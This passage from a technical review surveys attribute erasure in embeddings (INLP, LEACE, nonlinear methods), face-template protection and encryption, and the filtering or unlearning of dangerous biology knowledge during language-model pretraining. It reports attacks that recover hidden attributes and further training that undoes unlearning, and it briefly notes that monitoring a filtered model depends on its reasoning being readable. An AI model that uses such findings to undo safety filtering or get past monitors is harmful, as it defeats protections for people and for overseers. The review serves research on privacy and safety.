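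Mild censoring of the third layer, an intermediate setting, did much better. It lowered performance by 0.6 points, and no re-purposed version beat training from scratch by more than 1.5 points. This was the most favourable of 15 settings, so the result may be partly due to luck, but it deserves a follow-up.

The researchers measured how censoring one layer affects the others using CKA, a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Censoring changed the targeted layer most. With mild or moderate censoring of a lower layer, the higher layers still resembled those of the uncensored network. The same was true of the lower layers when they censored a higher one. Censoring one layer therefore doesn't protect the rest of the network.

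Measured with the same score, the lower layers of a network trained to tell men from women closely resembled those of networks trained to recognise race or identity, and the resemblance appeared very early in training. The higher layers of the gender and identity networks were also similar. This fits the view that many tasks share the same basic visual features, and would explain why hiding an attribute in the lower layers so easily damages the main task.

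Song and Shmatikov suggest that networks learn these general features partly because the training data is varied. A class such as "women" contains many different people, and earlier theory indicates that networks learn simpler solutions when each class contains fewer distinct groups. To test this, they trained one classifier on faces of 50 people and another on faces of 500, with the same number of photographs. The classifier trained on 50 people stayed closer to its random starting point.

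This indicates that more varied data changes a network more, which is only part of the conjecture. Probing both classifiers for race would have directly tested the other part, that the changes reveal more about people.

### Better adversaries and fresh probes

Researchers still work on adversarial training, partly because editing finished embeddings has its own weaknesses. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studied race in vectors exported from language models. It found that such edits mostly affect what linear probes can recover, and it recommends removing the attribute during training instead.

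Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report some of the best results. They placed a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the classifier, and trained both BERT and the scrubber against an adversary. They tested the scrubber's output with newly trained probes, using Elazar and Goldberg's tweets among other data. On a scale where guessing gives 50, the probe's score fell from 68.6 to 48.6 for sex and from 59.0 to 50.5 for age, while the network detected mentions as well as before. For race, the probe's score fell from 81.7 to 58.2, and the network's score for sentiment fell by four points.

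BERT's own output, one step before the scrubber, still gave a score of 69.7 for race, so the protection covers only the final embedding. In another experiment, hiding either age or sex alone also made the other harder to read. This is the opposite of the "whack-a-mole" effect that Stadler and colleagues describe, and it suggests that the scrubber discards information fairly broadly.

The researchers also prove that their method leaks nothing under conditions that include the adversary predicting the attribute as accurately as possible and training converging. These conditions failed in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, so the proof offers little reassurance about networks trained in practice.

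Most later papers at least test with a new probe. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses one with about twice the capacity of its adversary. *PASS* compares several adversarially trained methods and finds that all leak little to their own adversary but much more to a new one. Öztürk and colleagues, who train their face-template protection against an attribute classifier, warn that an attribute the adversary can't predict may still be present.

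Success can also depend heavily on the settings. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tried three versions of a network for chest X-rays, each trained against several adversaries. Probes for demographic information had AUCs from 0.52 to 0.77, while the AUC for detecting disease stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. Only one version met the paper's criterion for removal, and it had missed that criterion during development.

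The most telling recent failure comes from research on ageing. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. They tried to remove information about the mouse's sex, the tissue, the sequencing equipment and the source study, so that the networks would work on data from other laboratories. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times per training step and the encoder twice.

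The adversary's predictions of the attributes became less accurate as training went on. Yet logistic regression, a linear probe, still recovered considerable information about the attributes from the finished embeddings. Stronger censoring usually reduced this information but never eliminated it. The adversary had several layers and could have represented anything the linear probe found, so it was large enough. It more likely failed because it lagged behind the encoder as the encoder changed.

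Two details of the study may have made the leak worse. Paul and colleagues point out that some attributes may be correlated with age, in which case removing them conflicts with predicting age. They also kept the version of the network from each run that predicted age best, regardless of how much it leaked, so they may have passed over versions that leaked less.

Speaker recognition is a harder case, because sex helps to tell speakers apart. Olijslager and colleagues trained an encoder on recordings of thousands of volunteers, without using their names, and added adversaries for sex, age group and accent. As they increased $\lambda$ from 1 to 5, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 85% to 67%. The error rate for deciding whether two recordings came from the same speaker rose from 31% to 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

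These probe scores are hard to interpret because 80% of the speakers were men, so always guessing "male" would score about 80%. The scores for age and accent barely changed with $\lambda$, but they were below the score from always guessing the most common group. The study therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training failed to remove age and accent or there was little to remove.

Olijslager and colleagues also split the embedding in two, training one part to contain sex, age and accent and the other to contain everything else. Linear probes on the second part identified sex with 58% to 70% accuracy. But the second part was nearly useless for recognising speakers, with an AUC between 0.39 and 0.63 for matching them.

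## Removing attributes by projection, and protecting stored templates

Adversarial training changes the encoder, so it doesn't help someone who has only the finished embeddings. Erasure edits the embeddings themselves. The simplest kind trains a linear probe for the attribute and removes the direction the probe uses. If $w$ is the probe's list of weights, rescaled to length 1, the edited embedding is

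$$z' = z - (w \cdot z)\,w$$

The probe then gives everyone the same score, but a different probe may still work.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT. It repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the directions the probe uses. Multiplying these projections gives a single matrix that can be applied to any new embedding.

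Repeating the projection can remove useful information along with the attribute. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is $v+1$ for men and $v-1$ for women. The second is $v$, which describes something useful and has the same distribution in men and women. A classifier for sex will subtract the second number from the first, because the difference is always 1 for men and −1 for women. Projecting out that direction gives $(v+\frac12,\, v+\frac12)$ for men and $(v-\frac12,\, v-\frac12)$ for women. Men still have higher values on average, so a second classifier can do better than guessing. Projecting out its direction removes $v$ as well, leaving $(0, 0)$ for everyone.

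Deleting the direction that joins the average man to the average woman would have been better. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, they compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word embeddings. One mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

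### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves why this works for linear predictors, which output $b + Wz$, and convex losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never less than the loss of the average prediction. Under any such loss, no linear predictor can predict the attribute better than a constant if and only if every group has the same average embedding, or equivalently, the attribute has zero covariance with every number in the embedding.

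The "if" part follows from convexity, which makes a linear predictor's average loss within a group at least as large as its loss at the group's average embedding. If all the groups share one average, the predictor gives the same output there for every group, so a constant predictor that always gives that output has no higher loss.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance:

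$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average embedding, and $W$ now stands for a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the directions correlated with the attribute after this rescaling, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with $k$ values, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions.

| Method | Men | Women |
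|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | $(v+1,\, v)$ | $(v-1,\, v)$ |
| INLP, one round | $(v+\frac12,\, v+\frac12)$ | $(v-\frac12,\, v-\frac12)$ |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\, 0)$ | $(0,\, 0)$ |
| Mean projection | $(0,\, v)$ | $(0,\, v)$ |
| LEACE | $(v,\, v)$ | $(v,\, v)$ |

Mean projection sets the first number to zero. LEACE subtracts only the 1 or −1 that depends on sex and keeps the part that can be predicted from the second number. If $v$ has a variance of 1, the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

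Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by using each to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's embeddings. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to do better than always guessing the most common label. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Some of the damage in Elazar and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from deleting unrelated information.

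The researchers also applied LEACE to every layer of a language model in turn. Unedited, LLaMA 7B needs 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text, and deleting random directions left this unchanged. Removing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised it to 1.73 bits. SAL, an older method that also equalises the averages but makes larger edits, raised it to 3.24 bits. Both methods give the same linear guarantee, so testing SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

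The results are more modest for fairness. When the researchers removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings. LEACE makes the average embedding the same for men and women overall, but the averages for male and female nurses can still differ. A study by He and colleagues found the same weakness in X-rays, where chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

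### Four points that defeat a linear eraser

In the earlier example of two numbers, each 1 or −1, the attribute is whether they are equal. The equal pairs are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the unequal pairs are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average $(0,0)$, so LEACE leaves all four points where they are.

A logistic model gives each point the score $b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. In the first group the two scores are $b + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 + w_2)$, and in the second they are $b + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 - w_2)$. Both pairs average $b$. Since the loss is convex, nonzero weights increase it, and the best fit gives every point a 50% chance of belonging to each group. Yet the product $z_1 z_2$ is 1 throughout the first group and −1 throughout the second, so a probe that multiplies the coordinates classifies every point correctly.

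A linear rule can still get three of the four points right, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Similarly, He and colleagues note that a linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 even when the group averages are equal, because AUC depends on how the score ranks people. A logistic probe's failure after LEACE therefore confirms that the edit worked as designed, but is not an independent test of privacy. Kim and colleagues' neural network, which could still predict sex from linearly edited X-ray embeddings, is a much better guide to what an attacker could do.

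### Nonlinear erasure

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends projection to nonlinear probes. Its method trains a neural network to predict the attribute, moves each embedding towards that network's decision boundary, and repeats the process with a new network. Like INLP, it protects against the probes it has trained.

Kernel methods represent embeddings with a larger set of features, such as products of coordinates, and linearly erase the attribute from those features. In the four-point example, removing the feature $z_1 z_2$ would be enough. But Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built with one kernel have not worked well against other kernels. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and it would have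 to be erased without the key.

Newer methods try to make the groups' entire distributions match, not only their averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a learned projection to do this, and describes the problem as largely open. Keeping only the first coordinate of the four points would make the distributions match, since that coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups, but it would discard the second coordinate.

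Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. For an attribute $s$ that is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, they could estimate it as

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_i\, s_j\, k(z_i, z_j)$$

where $k$ scores the similarity of two embeddings. The sum is large if embeddings from the same group are more alike than embeddings from different groups. With $k = z_i \cdot z_j$, the four points give 0, so the dependence is invisible. With $k = (z_i \cdot z_j)^2$ they give 2. For a rich enough $k$, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are completely independent, in which case no probe of any kind can work.

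The Obliviator method trains a series of small encoders. Each one makes its output depend less on the attribute while preserving the output's dependence on the original embedding and, if labels are available, on the task. Between encoders, a second step rearranges the embedding to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to extract.

The researchers tested Obliviator on biographies and tweets, using several nonlinear probes and reporting the most accurate. On every dataset, it brought the probes' accuracy close to the rate from always guessing the most common group. The best rival method left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above that rate on BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above it on embeddings without fine-tuning. The rivals included the scrubber of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues.

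This is the strongest evidence so far that nonlinear erasure can work in practice. But the theoretical guarantee applies to the true distribution, and the researchers can only estimate HSIC from a sample. They found that erasure involved a worse trade-off when the sample was skewed, with one race overrepresented among the happy tweets and the other among the sad tweets.

The loss from erasing an attribute also depends on the language model. With DeepSeek's embeddings and profession labels, erasing gender from the biographies made profession predictions only mildly worse. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off may reflect what a model has learned rather than a link in the real world. This can be only partly right, because the minimum error from hiding an attribute depends on the data, not the model.

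*MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator can change an embedding's length, which would be a problem when putting it back into the original network. It proposes a constraint, usable with any eraser, that keeps edited embeddings close to naturally occurring ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a version of the embedding that is independent of the attribute. It also trains a decoder, much as Moyer and colleagues did, to rebuild the original from that version and the attribute. The paper derives nonlinear guarantees from independence and reconstruction together, so the protection is only as good as the independence that training achieves.

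### Deleting parts of a face template

In biometrics, a template must still identify people after attributes are removed from it. In *Multi-IVE*, Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2023) tried to hide sex, age and ethnicity at once by deleting some of a template's numbers. Their method trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict each attribute, deletes the three numbers that help most, and repeats this up to 170 times. They developed it on 2,722 photographs and tested it on two other collections, with 6,000 people from each. The test groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time for sex and 33% for age and ethnicity, which had three groups each.

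On ordinary ArcFace templates, the method did no better than deleting numbers in a random order. With 400 of the 512 numbers deleted, a neural network still identified sex with about 85% accuracy and age group with about 60%. This is less surprising given that ArcFace's loss depends only on angles, so rotating all the embeddings and all the people's directions together leaves it unchanged. Nothing in the objective favors storing sex in a few particular numbers.

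The researchers then rotated the templates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most, and deleted components instead. This hid the attributes faster but also damaged recognition faster. With 300 components deleted, accuracy at predicting the attributes was 82% for sex, 61% for age and 72% for ethnicity. They measured recognition by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. In relative terms, this rate rose by 32% between 200 and 300 deletions, and by another 140% between 300 and 400.

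By the end, average accuracy on the three attributes had fallen to 42.8%, close to the 39% from guessing, but the equal error rate was 34.5%. Protecting the first five components from deletion lowered the equal error rate to 13.6%, which is still very poor for face recognition, and raised attribute accuracy to 48.7%.

### Separating sex from identity

Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues (2020), in *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, got much better recognition by retraining the representation. Their network, PFRNet, takes a finished face embedding of 512 numbers and splits it into 496 numbers for identity and 16 for sex. A decoder must be able to rebuild the original from the two parts. To keep sex out of the identity part, training minimises

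$$L_\alpha = \left\lVert\, \overline{z^{\alpha}}_{\text{women}} - \overline{z^{\alpha}}_{\text{men}} \right\rVert, \qquad \alpha = 1, 2$$

where $\overline{z^{\alpha}}$ is a group's average after raising each number in the identity part to the power $\alpha$. The loss is zero if each number has the same average and the same average square in both sexes. A further loss pushes men and women apart in the other 16 numbers. Engineers can then store the identity part and discard the rest.

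| Test collection | Errors in predicting sex, before and after | Equal error rate for recognition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.8%, 43.5% | 5.9%, 8.6% |
| LFW | 4.9%, 41.4% | 1.8%, 2.8% |
| Adience | 14.5%, 50.2% | 5.6%, 6.4% |

An earlier version of Melzi and colleagues' method, tuned to keep recognition errors low, had the same 8.6% equal error rate on CelebA but raised errors in predicting sex to only 21.4%. PFRNet still doesn't fully separate sex from identity, because the 16 numbers meant to encode sex could also be used to identify people, with an equal error rate of about 25%.

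The errors in predicting sex are limited evidence that it was removed, because Bortolato and colleagues tested only logistic regression. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, logistic regression fails exactly when the groups have equal averages, so the test measures how well training minimised its own loss. It could miss a difference like the one in the four-point example, where each coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups. There, $L_\alpha$ is zero for every $\alpha$, but the product of the coordinates still separates the groups perfectly.

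*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) introduced a better test. The attacker needs a small set of faces with known attributes and must be able to run the protection method, but doesn't need to know how it works. The attacker compares a stolen template with protected templates of the labelled faces and finds the most similar ones, since faces that a recogniser rates as similar usually belong to people of the same sex. This attack identified sex with up to about 90% accuracy against two leading schemes.

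The attack relies on similar faces having similar protected templates, which is hard to avoid. Different photographs of one person must still produce similar templates, and a smooth transformation that achieves this tends to keep similar-looking strangers close together too. In principle, a scheme could keep each person's photographs together and scatter different people at random, but it would have to do so for people whose photographs weren't used to build it.

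### Removing identity from general image embeddings

Some companies want to find forged documents by searching for images with the same background, but privacy rules may prevent them from recognising faces. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at the identity-verification company Persona tried to remove identity information from four encoders not trained to recognise people: CLIP, the self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3, and SSCD, which detects copied images.

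They took 20 photographs of each of 320 people and averaged each person's embeddings, which cancels much of the variation in pose and background. They subtracted the overall average and found the $r$ directions along which the people's averages differed most. With those directions as the columns of $U_r$, the projection is

$$P = I - U_r U_r^{\top}$$

They used $r = 256$ for DINOv2 and 192 for the others. For CLIP, this removes 192 of 512 dimensions, compared with the single direction that LEACE removes for a two-valued attribute.

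The main attacker learned a linear map that brings photographs of the same person together. The researchers chose its threshold using other people, aiming to accept only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They then tested it on 80 new people from each of two collections. These are the percentages of true matches it found when it had 16 photographs of each training person:

| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
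|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| ArcFace, for comparison | 94.0 | not tested | 79.6 | not tested |

A projection fitted on one collection usually worked about as well on the other. It also did little harm to other uses. Classifiers for everyday objects kept 93% to 101% of their original accuracy with CLIP and the DINO models, and SSCD kept 95% of its ability to find copied images.

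At this threshold, guessing would find 0.01% of true matches. CLIP's 13% is over a thousand times that rate, so George and colleagues are too generous in describing the remaining access to identity as near chance. The figures are also unstable. In a separate comparison of different values of $r$, with apparently the same data and attacker, CLIP went from 7.3% to 3.5%. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to check a false match rate of one in 10,000.

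The researchers also tried a neural network as the attacker, and on CelebA it found 26.9% of true matches from CLIP before the projection and 0.5% afterwards. But the linear attacker still found 13% afterwards, so the neural network must have missed information that was there, and its low score is poor evidence that the projection stops nonlinear attacks.

Four methods for rebuilding faces from embeddings succeeded 67% to 100% of the time with face recognisers. With the general encoders, they mostly failed even before the projection, so this test couldn't show whether the projection helped. Most of the protection comes from the choice of encoder, and the projection adds to it. The same projection wouldn't work for a face recogniser's templates, because it would remove the information they are meant to store.

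### Encrypting the whole template

Encryption takes a different approach, hiding everything in a template from anyone without the key. Ordinary encryption would force a server to decrypt templates before comparing them. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. If $E$ encrypts and $D$ decrypts, then for a calculation $f$ the server can perform a corresponding calculation $g$ such that

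$$D\big(g(E(x), E(y))\big) = f(x, y)$$

The server never sees $x$, $y$ or the result. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) used this to compare faces. They compressed templates to 64 numbers, encrypted them, and then applied PolyProtect, which replaces groups of numbers with the values of polynomials that differ for each user. The encryption scheme supports only addition and multiplication, so they approximated the square root in the similarity formula with another polynomial.

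These are the accuracies for ArcFace templates from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 people in four age groups and four ethnic groups:

| Protection | Identity | Sex | Age group | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| Compression and PolyProtect | 84.3% | 90.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Compression, encryption and PolyProtect | 84.3% | 49.5% | 27.8% | 24.0% |

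Encryption reduced the attribute probes to roughly chance accuracy with no further loss in recognition. Adding enough random noise to hide sex, by contrast, cut identity accuracy to 0.2%. The probes are a weak test of the encrypted templates because they were simple classifiers trained on the encrypted data written out as text. Confidence in the protection rests instead on the mathematics of the encryption and the secrecy of the key.

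Kaushik and colleagues added PolyProtect as a second layer in case the key leaks. It is meant to stop a thief from reconstructing the original template, but the middle row of the table shows that it would hide little else. Without encryption, a probe could still identify sex 90% of the time. Anyone who legitimately holds the key can also decrypt the templates and run any probe on them.

Encryption therefore suits a database that thieves might steal, while erasure suits embeddings that a recipient needs to read and use. Encryption is also slow. Comparing two encrypted templates took about 1.1 seconds when each had 64 numbers, and 9.5 seconds when each had the original 512.

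## Keeping knowledge out of language models during pretraining

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of $T$ tokens, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. This is a single objective, as in face recognition, but almost any knowledge helps to predict some piece of text.

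A language model can learn something about a subject from very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Developers therefore filter the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge. The subject they want to keep out is called the forget domain, and everything the model should still be good at is the retain domain.

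### Filtering out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge of such biology with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safer stand-in for dangerous information.

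Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the researchers filtered in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a threshold are out.

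Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers trained one model with a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and discarded every document the term list had flagged. For another model, they used the classifier only in the last part of training, which drew on higher-quality text.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

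### Further training

The usual alternative to filtering is unlearning, which changes a finished model's parameters to suppress a subject, whereas erasure changes only the embeddings. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on text about that subject and preserve them on other text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

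The filtered and unlearned models differed when the researchers trained them further on text about the forget domain. Earlier work had undone unlearning within several hundred training steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which was over ten times as much as the unlearned models withstood. Circuit breaking also lost its effect when the further training used Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Those articles can't have taught the missing facts, so the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned models' parameters.

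Song and Shmatikov's classifiers still revealed race after training on faces of only one race. A fact found in only a few technical documents is evidently much harder to reconstruct from other material.

The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the models read in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of further training could probably run thousands. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder, and note that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. Nobody has measured how much the need for such text would slow down a determined group.

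### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing facts if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the general ability to read scientific prose and draw conclusions from it.

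Circuit breaking made models fail even when they were given the answer, so the two methods complement each other. But no model resisted further training combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model at all. This is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for a task that requires combining many documents, where a model could save a lot of work.

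A company that runs the model on its own servers could use this weakness by giving trusted customers access to a database of the withheld material and denying it to everyone else.

### Filtering out single tokens

GPT-2 learned its French from short phrases inside English documents. Removing every document that contained a French phrase would have discarded a lot of harmless English. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

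They first had to label individual tokens. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were strongly active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that weakly activated a medical feature, so all three words in "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Finally, they trained a classifier that needs much less compute on these labels and ran it on all the training data.

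One version of the method, loss masking, leaves medical tokens in the text but gives no reward for predicting them:

$$L = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad m_i = 0 \text{ for medical tokens and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which keeps the token out of the model's input. When token filtering and document filtering made models with 521 million parameters equally bad at medicine, token filtering reduced their performance on biology less.

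To express the effect as a single number, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained with medical tokens removed, predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute.

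The larger number, a 7,000-fold slowdown, calls for some caution because it apparently relies on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one in the comparison. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of text grows in proportion, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that loss on medical text favours loss masking, which directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens.

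They therefore also tested the largest models on questions. Models filtered by either method scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so models with very different slowdowns can get similar exam results. The gap was clearer in open-ended answers, where the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed the open-ended answers less.

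### Why the slowdown grows with model size

Both kinds of filtering produced larger slowdowns in larger models. The reason is that loss falls with compute $C$ along a curve, and filtering makes the curve for medical text flatter. Suppose that the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

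If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, training with 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. But $\beta$ is still positive, so a large filtered model predicts medical text better than a small filtered one, even though it falls further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from a few examples that slip through a filter or appear in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether dangerous abilities can emerge from entirely harmless text. These experiments used models too small to settle either question.

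Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help if the trend reversed, because a model that lacks knowledge would have to work through a dangerous problem at length, and a monitor could notice this. Their argument assumes the model reasons in text the monitor can read.

### Knowledge and toxicity

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

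They suggest that the difference depends on how precise the content is. A technical fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model not trained on them can't easily infer it. A model needs no special information to produce abuse, because insults mostly use ordinary words and it learns about hostility from novels and news reports. A model may also need examples of toxic language to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

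Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the pretraining data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. If models need examples to recognise what they should avoid, the removal should have made this harder. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The model pretrained without medical tokens then refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

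Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a model that never learned to predict them, whereas toxic text uses familiar words.

A linear probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the larger filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. Probes on the filtered models were much less successful at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore represent that a text is medical while having little medical knowledge, so a successful probe for a subject is weak evidence that the model is competent in it.

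### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters misclassify some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used could catch 98% of the relevant documents only by flagging more harmless documents than relevant ones. A more lenient filter would keep more of the harmless documents but also let more of the forget domain through.

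Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that tolerates some documents about the forget domain being left unlabelled. They trained on text about this domain rather than discarding it, but controlled which parameters it could change. Their procedure adds neurons to some layers, directs most of what the model learns from labelled text into them, and deletes them after training. A short round of training on other text then repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

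One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering on a small model trained on children's stories, where the aim was to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to relearn through retraining.

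Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have specialised in forests, they also become active on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the model's errors on them, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories. In another experiment, they confined the learning signal for the word "California" to a single internal number. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not confined the signal for those words.

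Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called it selective gradient masking. They divide the parameters into a small removable part, $\theta_f$, and the rest, $\theta_r$, and treat three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as the forget domain, the model uses all its parameters, but training changes only $\theta_f$.
- On text that is confidently labelled as something else, the model runs with $\theta_f$ set to zero, and training changes only $\theta_r$.
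- On all other text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, they permanently set $\theta_f$ to zero. The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without $\theta_f$.

To measure how well this method handles text that the labels miss, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. With filtering, the missed tokens would have stayed in the training data and had their full effect. This percentage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

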